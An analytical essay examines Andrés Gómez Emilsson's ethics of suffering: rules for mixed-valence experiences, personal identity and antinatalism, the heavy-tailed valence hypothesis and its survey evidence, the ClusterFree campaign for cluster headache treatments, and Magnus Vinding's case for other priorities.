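Anyone who wants to minimise suffering has to decide which experiences are bad enough to prevent. Mixed valence makes this harder than it sounds, because so many experiences contain both pleasure and pain. Gómez Emilsson uses a triangle from Johnson's *Principia Qualia*, whose corners stand for purely pleasant, purely painful and purely neutral experience. Every experience has a place in the triangle according to its proportions of each. He then describes three rules that a negative utilitarian might adopt:

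- **Net valence:** an experience is acceptable if the pleasure in it outweighs the pain.
- **No pain:** any pain is unacceptable, however much pleasure accompanies it.
- **At least half pleasant:** an experience is acceptable if at least 50 percent of it is pleasant, whatever the rest is like.

The percentages below are invented for three experiences: attending a wedding with a bad back, spending a quiet afternoon on the sofa, and taking a long flight with good films. In this example, one point of pleasure cancels one point of pain.

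| Experience | Pleasant / painful / neutral | Net valence | No pain | At least half pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 60 / 30 / 10 | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Afternoon | 40 / 0 / 60 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Flight | 30 / 40 / 30 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The rules give different results for two of the three experiences, even if everyone applying them agrees on exactly how each one feels. More accurate measurements of valence therefore wouldn't settle which rule is right. This casts some doubt on Gómez Emilsson's hope that understanding valence will reveal which form of utilitarianism is true, unless that understanding includes more than measurement.

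He doesn't choose between the rules, but some have stranger results than others. Requiring an experience to be half pleasant is a peculiar rule for a negative utilitarian, since it rules out a painless afternoon that isn't pleasant enough. It would also permit an experience that was half agony. The no-pain rule avoids both results and fits Pearce's gradients, but it rules out almost every day anyone has ever lived. The net valence rule is the closest to how people usually judge their own experiences. It is also the closest to classical utilitarianism, since it lets pleasure make up for pain within the same experience.

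Percentages can also leave out how intense the feelings are. If the painful 30 percent of the wedding were a cluster headache, few people would call the experience acceptable because 60 percent of it was pleasant. The percentages would have to reflect both intensity and how much of the experience each feeling fills.

Gómez Emilsson uses another case to show why it matters who has which feelings. In the first scenario, one person has an intense headache and an intense stomach ache, while another has very pleasant sensations in both places. In the second, each person has one of the pains and one of the pleasures. He thinks the second is much better, because a strong pleasant sensation makes a pain elsewhere in the body far more tolerable. Someone who only wants to minimise total pain would have no reason to prefer either. Gómez Emilsson suggests that skilled meditators can dilute pain in this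 way, using equanimity or the bliss of the jhanas.

Under the net valence rule, the first scenario contains one unacceptable experience and the second may contain none. Under the no-pain rule, the second contains more unacceptable experiences than the first, because two people are in pain instead of one. A classical utilitarian who added up all the pleasures and pains would be indifferent between the scenarios, like the person who counted only pain.

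One reader objected that he had redescribed the facts, arguing that a pleasure makes a pain less painful rather than offsetting a pain that stays just as bad. Being whipped during consensual sex feels different from being whipped elsewhere, and people on opiates still notice a pain but mind it less. If the reader is right, the second scenario contains less pain, and someone who wants to minimise pain can prefer it without any new rule.

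Gómez Emilsson says that the pleasure needn't blunt the pain directly, and that how it helps is still a mystery. But by his own account, opioids change the pain itself, which supports the reader's view, since pleasure might do the same. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate the headache and their overall state separately, though they may not be able to separate the two. If a pleasant sensation elsewhere improved the overall rating without changing the headache rating, that would support Gómez Emilsson.

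### Can later happiness repay a sufferer?

Gómez Emilsson's *Open Individualism and Antinatalism* (2018) questions the assumption that we will be there to enjoy our own futures. Most of us would accept an unpleasant hour for the sake of a good year because we make this assumption. The ordinary view, which he calls Closed Individualism, is that you start existing at birth and stop at death. According to Empty Individualism, you are only a moment of experience, and the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow is somebody else. According to Open Individualism, that person is you, and so is everyone else.

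Gómez Emilsson argues against Closed Individualism, the ordinary view of personal identity, on the grounds that nobody can say what carries a person's identity through time. He rejects memory, the obvious candidate, because we reconstruct our memories every time we recall them, and some of them are false. If someone copied all your memories into another brain, there would seem to be two of you. If you swapped memories with a friend one at a time, no particular swap would turn you into the friend. Proposals based on shared matter or causal connection face similar counterexamples. He concludes that Closed Individualism is a convention that evolution has made very natural to us.

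If Empty Individualism is true, there is no way to "make it up to someone" for past suffering. A moment of agony is a whole subject whose entire existence is agony, and any later happiness belongs to other subjects. Gómez Emilsson thinks this makes negative utilitarianism easier to defend.

Empty Individualism rules out compensation, but classical utilitarianism never depended on compensation. Classical utilitarians already let one person's joy outweigh another person's pain, which critics have long complained about. If Empty Individualism is true, utilitarians can treat the moments of one life in the same way and reach the same totals as before. Nor does the view give suffering priority over happiness, because it makes a moment of bliss a being whose whole existence is wonderful, just as it makes a moment of agony a being whose whole existence is terrible.

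To conclude that suffering takes priority, Gómez Emilsson needs a further principle, such as that benefits to some can't justify severe suffering for others. Moderate negative utilitarianism would also work, since it gives suffering extra weight whenever the sufferer and the beneficiary are different people. Under Empty Individualism they always are, so the extra weight would apply to every choice. The philosopher Joseph Mendola proposed a similar principle, which according to Knutsson is that we should improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world.

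These principles become very demanding once every moment is a separate subject. Climbing a mountain for the view would mean imposing sore legs on some subjects so that others could enjoy it. Mendola's principle permits a painful visit to the dentist if it prevents a worse moment later, but not if it prevents a thousand moments that are each slightly less bad than the visit. A person could accept these results, but they depend on the added principle, which Empty Individualism doesn't imply.

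Gómez Emilsson also isn't convinced that Empty Individualism is true. In the 2018 essay he suspected that Open Individualism was correct, and he has since said that it may be impossible to decide between the two. Under Open Individualism, the subject who suffers also enjoys everything good, so compensation is possible and his objection to outweighing suffering with happiness no longer applies. Open Individualism also implies that no one can avoid any of the suffering, because the same subject experiences all of it.

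He suggests that Open Individualism might instead help to decide between total utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise its average level. If you are always somewhere in the universe, perhaps it matters how good your experiences are on the whole, not how many there are.

A thought experiment in the 2018 essay shows how total and average utilitarianism differ. You can have an hour-long meal, or the same meal interrupted halfway by ten quintillion years of perfectly neutral experience, which you will not remember. The totals of pleasure and pain are the same, so a total utilitarian should be indifferent. An average utilitarian should greatly prefer the uninterrupted meal, because the neutral years bring the average down almost to zero. But if the hour were torture, an average utilitarian should greatly prefer the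 interruption, although the torture would be just as long and intense. Average utilitarianism is therefore an uncomfortable choice for someone mainly concerned with agony.

### Antinatalism

If negative utilitarianism is true, it may seem better for nobody to be born. The philosopher David Benatar has given a well-known defence of antinatalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that being born can bring both good and bad, while not being born can only be good.

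Gómez Emilsson replies that this argument assumes Closed Individualism, since it concerns a person who could be harmed by coming into existence. Suppose you can give either one being twenty years of life or two similar beings ten years each. On the ordinary view, the second option creates twice as many subjects. On Empty Individualism, the two options are morally equivalent because each contains twenty years of similar moments, so the question is which experiences should exist rather than who should be born.

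He still takes antinatalism seriously. He thinks that Empty Individualism provides a stronger case for it than Benatar's argument does, and that even someone who only suspects Empty Individualism might be true should give antinatalism serious thought. But he rejects it as a policy because compassionate people who have no children leave the future to the less compassionate. He therefore suggests that antinatalists should be among the people who reproduce the most.

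That argument works only if compassion is substantially heritable, and it leaves out how far people can spread their values by persuasion. He says in the same essay that arguments about personal identity can still persuade people to care about all sentient beings. A childless philosopher who makes such arguments might do more to spread compassion than a couple who have many children.

He also opposes any attempt to destroy the world. Critics of negative utilitarianism have traditionally objected that it requires the end of all sentient life. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises the theory to avoid this result, replacing suffering with the frustration of needs. Gómez Emilsson instead argues that destruction wouldn't work. We could affect only our own part of the universe, and a failed attempt might be ethically catastrophic. If past and future are as real as the present, which he thinks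 likely, suffering that has already happened can't be undone either.

He proposes developing commercially successful technology that raises people's normal level of happiness. Happy people would want to help with that, but very few would join a movement that offers "at best nothing". These are sensible reasons not to try to end the world, but they don't show that ending it would be wrong if someone had a painless method that was certain to work. Anyone who finds it absurd to accept ending the world even then still has an objection to strict negative utilitarianism.

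### How well the labels fit

"Hedonistic utilitarian" describes his reasoning fairly well. He treats the quality of experience as the only thing we know to have value in itself, and he compares ways of helping people by how much they improve it. But hedonistic utilitarians want the best total balance of pleasure over suffering, and he hasn't committed to either the total or the average, or decided whether pleasure and suffering carry equal weight.

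"Negative-leaning" describes Gómez Emilsson more accurately than "negative utilitarian". Knutsson and Vinding mention it as one of the labels for views that count happiness but generally put suffering first. If "negative utilitarian" means giving suffering complete or overriding priority, he has said that he leans that way and that he doesn't know, but he hasn't said that he accepts it.

He comes closest to the strict view at the end of the 2018 essay, where he says that we can enjoy the rest of the future in good conscience only after doing everything in our power to "close down hell". But this claim is mainly about what to do first. A classical utilitarian who thought, as he does, that the worst pains are vastly more intense than ordinary ones could easily choose the same order.

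## Extreme experiences and the priorities he draws from them

A utilitarian who gives pleasure and pain equal weight still needs to know how much of each there is, and Gómez Emilsson thinks most people badly misjudge this. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019), he argues that the worst pains are orders of magnitude worse than mild ones, and that pleasures vary just as widely. If so, a small share of experiences contains most of the world's suffering, and anyone who wanted to reduce the total would start with those experiences.

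### What a ten on the pain scale might mean

Doctors often ask patients to rate pain from 0 to 10. Gómez Emilsson thinks these ratings work roughly like the Richter scale for earthquakes, with each extra point multiplying the intensity, so a 10 is more than twice as painful as a 5. He cites Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of stinging insect sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. Schmidt said that ten honeybee stings (a 2) equal one harvester ant sting (a 3), and that ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting (a 4).

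If the hospital scale works the same way, an 8 is ten times as painful as a 7, a 9 is a hundred times as painful and a 10 is a thousand times. One hour at 10 would then contain as much pain as 1,000 hours at 7, which is about six weeks without a break.

He also cites the KIP scale, which people with cluster headaches use to rate their attacks. Its instructions define a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. If the points are evenly spaced, each point multiplies the pain by about 1.6, and an hour at 10 equals only about four hours at 7. Both scales count against the simple reading, but they differ by a factor of 250 on this comparison. Schmidt also introduced his rule fairly casually, with "I kind of tell people".

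Gómez Emilsson's more theoretical argument starts from Weber's law, according to which we notice proportional rather than absolute differences. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. One explanation is that the senses compress their input, so experience covers a modest range. Another is that experience covers the whole range, but we are bad at noticing small differences between intense feelings. He prefers the second explanation for pleasure and pain. Bursts of activity in the brain are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones occur far more often than they would under a bell curve, and he thinks the intensity of feeling may be too. This is weak evidence at most, since nobody has shown that a burst ten times as large feels ten times as strong.

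### The survey of 97 people

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) made the idea testable in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. The rival view is that the range is no more than tenfold, or that anything beyond that is too rare to matter.

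They derived five predictions. People should describe their most intense experience as over 100 times as intense as their mildest, and the gap from average to most intense should be larger than the gap from mildest to average. The most intense experience should be much more intense than the second most intense. A heavy-tailed distribution should fit people's answers better than a bell curve, and people asked directly should describe a vast range of imaginable feeling. The survey tested two of these predictions, the gap between the top two experiences and the fit of the distribution.

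The paper uses data from the pilot survey in the 2019 article, so it is a fuller analysis, not a replication. Gómez Emilsson had recruited 110 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and removed 13 likely bots. The remaining 97 named their most intense pleasures and pains, scored them from 0 to 10, and wrote how many times as intense the top one was as the next.

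The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain, so at least half of the respondents with usable answers rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second. At that ratio, about seven steps from the mildest experience to the most intense would cover a hundredfold range, since seven doublings multiply to 128. But this assumes that the gap at the top is typical of the gaps lower down. If the intensity of feelings is heavy-tailed, the top gap should be unusually large.

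To test the distribution, the authors simulated 1,000 people who each drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from either a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which has a heavier tail. The lognormal results matched the survey better in all three cases. But exaggeration could produce the same match. If a few people write "100 times" when they mean "much worse", the answers will have a heavy tail regardless of how intensity was distributed in the experiences themselves. The authors suggest that future surveys test how prone each respondent is to exaggerate.

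The results also call for caution because the sample was small and people were recalling events from years before. The survey did not specify whether it meant the worst minute or the worst month of someone's life. The most common pain listed was the death of a father, so some respondents may have been comparing months of grief with a few hours of pain from a broken arm. The paper describes the respondents as highly educated because they had a "master's qualification", but according to the 2019 article, "Masters" is a badge Mechanical Turk gives for reliable work.

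### Evidence that the scales are linear

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also discuss contrary evidence. In a pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues, 56 percent of participants said they used a 0–10 wellbeing scale linearly, and their average answers were consistent with those they gave on a 10,001-point scale. Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance that someone tries something new in an area of life, such as a job, rises roughly linearly with their stated dissatisfaction. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute argues that intense feeling probably uses energy, so natural selection should have made feelings only as strong as they needed to be.

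The paper suggests in response that the scale may be "kinked", with people using it more or less linearly up to 8 or 9, then squeezing a further tenfold range or more into the last point. The linear findings mostly concern everyday satisfaction, while the survey concerned extremes. The survey answers offer some support for this. On a linear scale, scoring two pains at 10 and 8 implies that the worse one was 1.25 times as bad. When asked directly, 86 percent of respondents gave a larger ratio for pain than their own scores implied, and 88 percent did so for pleasure.

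The kink is a sensible way to reconcile the evidence, but it is a much weaker claim than a tenfold increase at every point. The table shows how much the results differ between the two. Its last column uses Gómez Emilsson's estimate that people with cluster headaches spend about 70,670 person-years in pain each year, including 8,570 at 9 or above. For simplicity, the column counts time at 9 or above as a 10 and the rest as a 5.

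| Reading of the scale | Hours at 7 equal to one hour at 10 | Share of cluster headache pain at the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.4 | 22% |
| KIP (10 is ten times 5) | 4 | 58% |
| Kinked (linear to 9, then tenfold) | 13 | 71% |
| Tenfold at every point | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

Percy uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that these are only different ways of marking the scale, like measuring a table in millimetres instead of metres. Someone who feels no pain is given it in tiny increments, and we count each time they notice a difference. A being with a wider range of pain would report more steps, so the range is a property of the being rather than of the scale.

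That seems right, but counting steps doesn't measure their size, because the person would report the same number whether or not the steps were equal. If there are 200 equal steps, the worst pain is 200 times the first. If each step is 5 percent more painful than the last, as Gómez Emilsson's reading of Weber's law suggests, the worst is more than 16,000 times the first.

### Why suffering comes first, and why bliss matters too

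Giving priority to extreme suffering doesn't require negative utilitarianism. Someone who counts a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain equally, and accepts the tenfold reading, should put an hour of the worst pain ahead of weeks of serious but lesser pain. Even on the kinked reading, most cluster headache suffering occurs in about an eighth of the time patients spend in pain. On the linear reading, the case for starting with the extremes is much weaker and depends mostly on how cheaply we can prevent them.

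Gómez Emilsson thinks people who aren't utilitarians should also care about extreme suffering. In *Review of Log Scales* (2022), he draws an analogy with GDP. Few people think a country should maximise GDP above all else, but nobody would ignore a policy that cut it by 99.9 percent. Likewise, anyone who already gave suffering some weight should give extreme suffering more on learning that it is far worse than they had supposed. This is a good argument if they have in fact learnt this, but someone who always thought torture was beyond comparison with a headache may have little to revise.

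The same reasoning applies to pleasure. If the best experiences are 100 times better than a good meal, a safe and lasting way to produce them could be very valuable. In the 2019 survey, four of the 97 respondents listed MDMA among their three best experiences. Gómez Emilsson cites other surveys in which about 12 percent of people have taken it. If the same share applies to his sample, about 12 respondents had tried it, and perhaps a third of them ranked it that highly. He concludes that inventing a sustainable version would matter for civilisation as a whole. Four people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and a drug that many users rank in their top three need not be 100 times better than anything else.

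If the distributions of pleasure and suffering have equally heavy tails, weighting the two equally doesn't by itself put relieving agony before creating bliss. The order then depends on practical matters such as cost, how long the effects last and how likely a project is to succeed. Treating cluster headaches does well on these criteria if the treatments work, because the patients are identifiable and already know what relief would mean. By contrast, nobody yet has a reliable way to give people lasting bliss.

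### QRI's mission and its case for the work

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) states its mission in four parts: develop a precise mathematical language for experience, understand valence, map the full range of possible experiences, and build technologies that improve the lives of sentient beings. *History & 2021 Strategy* (Zuckerman, 2021) listed only three parts, omitting the mapping. Andrew Zuckerman, then QRI's executive director, described an accurate "valence meter" as one of the institute's guiding aims. Such a meter could improve treatments for chronic pain, show how animals are faring, and help people decide what values to give an advanced AI. By then, QRI had spent about $125,000 in total and was trying to raise $1.5 million.

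QRI defends its work by three tests that effective altruists use to compare causes:

- **Importance:** valence is central to ethics, and a theory of it could change which beings and which problems we put first.
- **Tractability:** the Qualia Research Institute offers its own past and current research as evidence that progress is possible.
- **Neglectedness:** researchers publish thousands of papers on consciousness every year, so QRI concedes that the field as a whole is "hardly neglected", but it considers its own approach virtually unique.

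Importance is the strongest of these. The case for tractability would be much better if QRI had a confirmed measure of valence, which it doesn't. An approach that is unique is neglected, but other researchers may have neglected it because they think it is wrong. QRI replies that most of them are functionalists, who hold that experience depends on what a system does and not on what it is physically made of, and that this explains why the field has made so little progress.

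### ClusterFree

In November 2025 QRI launched ClusterFree, a campaign for access to cluster headache treatments. Alfredo Parra leads it and Gómez Emilsson is a co-founder. About three million adults have the condition in any year. In 2019 only 47 percent of patients in the EU had unrestricted access even to the standard treatments, mainly oxygen and drugs called triptans. Many patients report that psilocybin and LSD prevent attacks and that DMT stops them within seconds, but most can't obtain these drugs legally.

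The campaign began with a global open letter and 11 national ones asking governments to act. In a December newsletter, ClusterFree (2025) reported 663 signatures from 45 countries, including 175 from patients, and said it hoped for 2,000 by the end of the year. By 13 December there were more than 800. ClusterFree was still run by two people, with Gómez Emilsson as an adviser. At the start of 2026 it was seeking money to hire staff, approach regulators in several countries and work with medical centres on supervised trials.

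Gómez Emilsson expects the campaign to succeed in stages over three to five years. He expects patients' testimony to attract respected supporters, whose backing would make the subject safe for doctors to discuss. One major medical centre would then publish clean results, and others would follow. He says the campaign isn't waiting for perfect randomised trials because each month of delay means a vast number of preventable attacks.

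There is much less controlled evidence than testimony. In 2022 Emmanuelle Schindler and colleagues at Yale published a placebo-controlled trial of psilocybin with 14 patients in its main analysis. Attacks fell by about three a week in the psilocybin group and stayed about the same in the placebo group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up without a placebo group, ten patients took psilocybin and their attacks fell by about half.

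Testimony can mislead here because attacks end without treatment, bouts of attacks subside, and people whose treatment failed have less reason to record a video. These factors are less likely to explain relief within seconds from an attack that normally lasts an hour. Reports of such rapid relief justify larger trials, and perhaps supervised access for patients whose other treatments have failed, but not Gómez Emilsson's confidence that the solution already exists.

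His estimate of the benefit, the 10<sup>12</sup> at the top of his scale of ways to help, is also very loose. He calculates it by counting a pinprick as one unit, and gives a likely range of 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. In one step he treats kidney stones as a 10 on standard pain scales, but the nine people who listed them in his own survey gave an average of about 6. The case for ClusterFree doesn't depend on this estimate, because patients who scream and consider suicide during attacks have a strong claim to help on any reading of the scale.

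### Consciousness against pure replicators

Gómez Emilsson's longer-term worry is that agents that don't care how anyone feels, which he calls pure replicators, may come to dominate the future. In *The Universal Plot* (2017), he describes history as a contest between consciousness and pure replicators. Our genes are presumably pure replicators, but we are not, because evolution happened to produce minds that care about their own happiness and other people's. He sees no guarantee that it will continue to do so.

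The argument concerns how an agent chooses the brains or computers that work for it. He writes the value of a system to its user as *U*(*e*, *v*), where *e* is how efficiently the system does a task and *v* is how good or bad the system feels while doing it. An altruist accepts a lower *e* to avoid a very negative *v*, while a pure replicator ignores *v*. As an invented example, suppose a suffering system completes 100 tasks with the energy a happy one needs for 90. If agents grow in proportion to the work they get done, a replicator using the suffering system will be nearly 200 times the size of an altruist using the happy one after 50 rounds of growth, assuming they started out equal.

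Even pure replicators will fill the universe with bliss if only pleasant feelings make a system more efficient, but they will fill it with suffering if only unpleasant ones do. If experience is no use at all, there may eventually be nobody to feel anything. Gómez Emilsson thinks it most likely that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are each useful for some tasks. He is encouraged that happy people tend to be productive and that people spend a lot of money on good experiences. As a remedy, he proposes looking for environments in which altruism is inherently an advantage, but he doesn't say what one would be like.

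The argument is sound if nothing restrains the competition. But laws against slavery and child labour also forbid some profitable ways of organising work, and the countries that adopted them have not lost out to those that didn't. Gómez Emilsson would reply that such restraints have to hold every time.

A society could also drift in this direction by pursuing stand-ins for wellbeing. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. Gómez Emilsson objects that these greatly understate how bad cluster headaches are, because attacks are brief and don't kill. A health service could maximise this measure without reducing the worst suffering. A valence meter is supposed to solve this problem, but a faulty one would be another stand-in, and more dangerous if people trusted it more.

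In his 2026 essay on value, he warns that errors in the science of consciousness could be locked in. For example, a society might decide that digital minds are conscious and hand the future over to billions of them, all reporting that they are happy. If QRI is right that consciousness depends on a system's physical make-up, those minds may feel nothing. But a society that wrongly accepted QRI's view could ignore digital minds that were suffering. Gómez Emilsson also doubts that AI running on classical computers could explore every kind of experience, so he wouldn't rely on it to discover the mistake later.

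### Vinding's case for other priorities

Magnus Vinding also wants to reduce suffering, but in *Why I don’t prioritize consciousness research* (2022) he gives four reasons for spending additional money or time elsewhere.

1. Scientific discoveries tend to come sooner or later whoever pursues them. Someone else would have found general relativity without Einstein, but the Russian Revolution could easily have turned out differently. Work on values and politics therefore makes more lasting difference.
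2. Many academic centres study consciousness, and none is devoted mainly to reducing the suffering of all beings impartially.
3. The main obstacle is unwillingness, not ignorance. Most Americans already say that farmed animals feel pain about as humans do, and factory farming continues.
4. Cruel people could use a better understanding of consciousness to cause more suffering.

Vinding and QRI disagree less about the facts of neglectedness than they seem to, since both say the wider field gets plenty of attention. They differ over whether mainstream researchers would eventually find what QRI is looking for. Vinding expects science to converge on the truth "provided that our hypotheses can be tested", which is a demanding condition in a field that still relies on self-report. QRI could fairly argue that a field full of functionalists might stay wrong for a very long time.

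They also differ over whether progress is held back more by a lack of concern or a lack of knowledge. Factory farming supports Vinding's emphasis on concern, and so, surprisingly, does ClusterFree. Patients found out for themselves, without any theory of valence, that psychedelics seemed to help, and the campaign mostly tries to persuade governments and doctors to care. Beings that can't speak for themselves, such as insects and digital minds, are better examples for QRI, because even people who are willing to help may not know whom to help or how.

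The rest of the dispute is about strategy. Vinding's argument from convergence holds only if science has time to correct itself, and the lock-in argument is that it does not. If people may soon make irreversible decisions about digital minds, finding the truth twenty years earlier could matter a great deal. But the same danger is also a reason to build institutions that keep such decisions open, as Vinding recommends. Gómez Emilsson calls for those institutions too, so on this point they differ mainly over how to divide money and effort.

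Gómez Emilsson has acknowledged the risk of misuse. He wrote in 2017 that finding out where pleasant and unpleasant feelings give a computational advantage might be both extremely important and "extremely dangerous". He pursues this research anyway because he thinks ignorance is even more dangerous. Vinding would first try to keep cruel people out of power, since an instrument that could help a doctor find the worst pain in a patient's life could also help a torturer.
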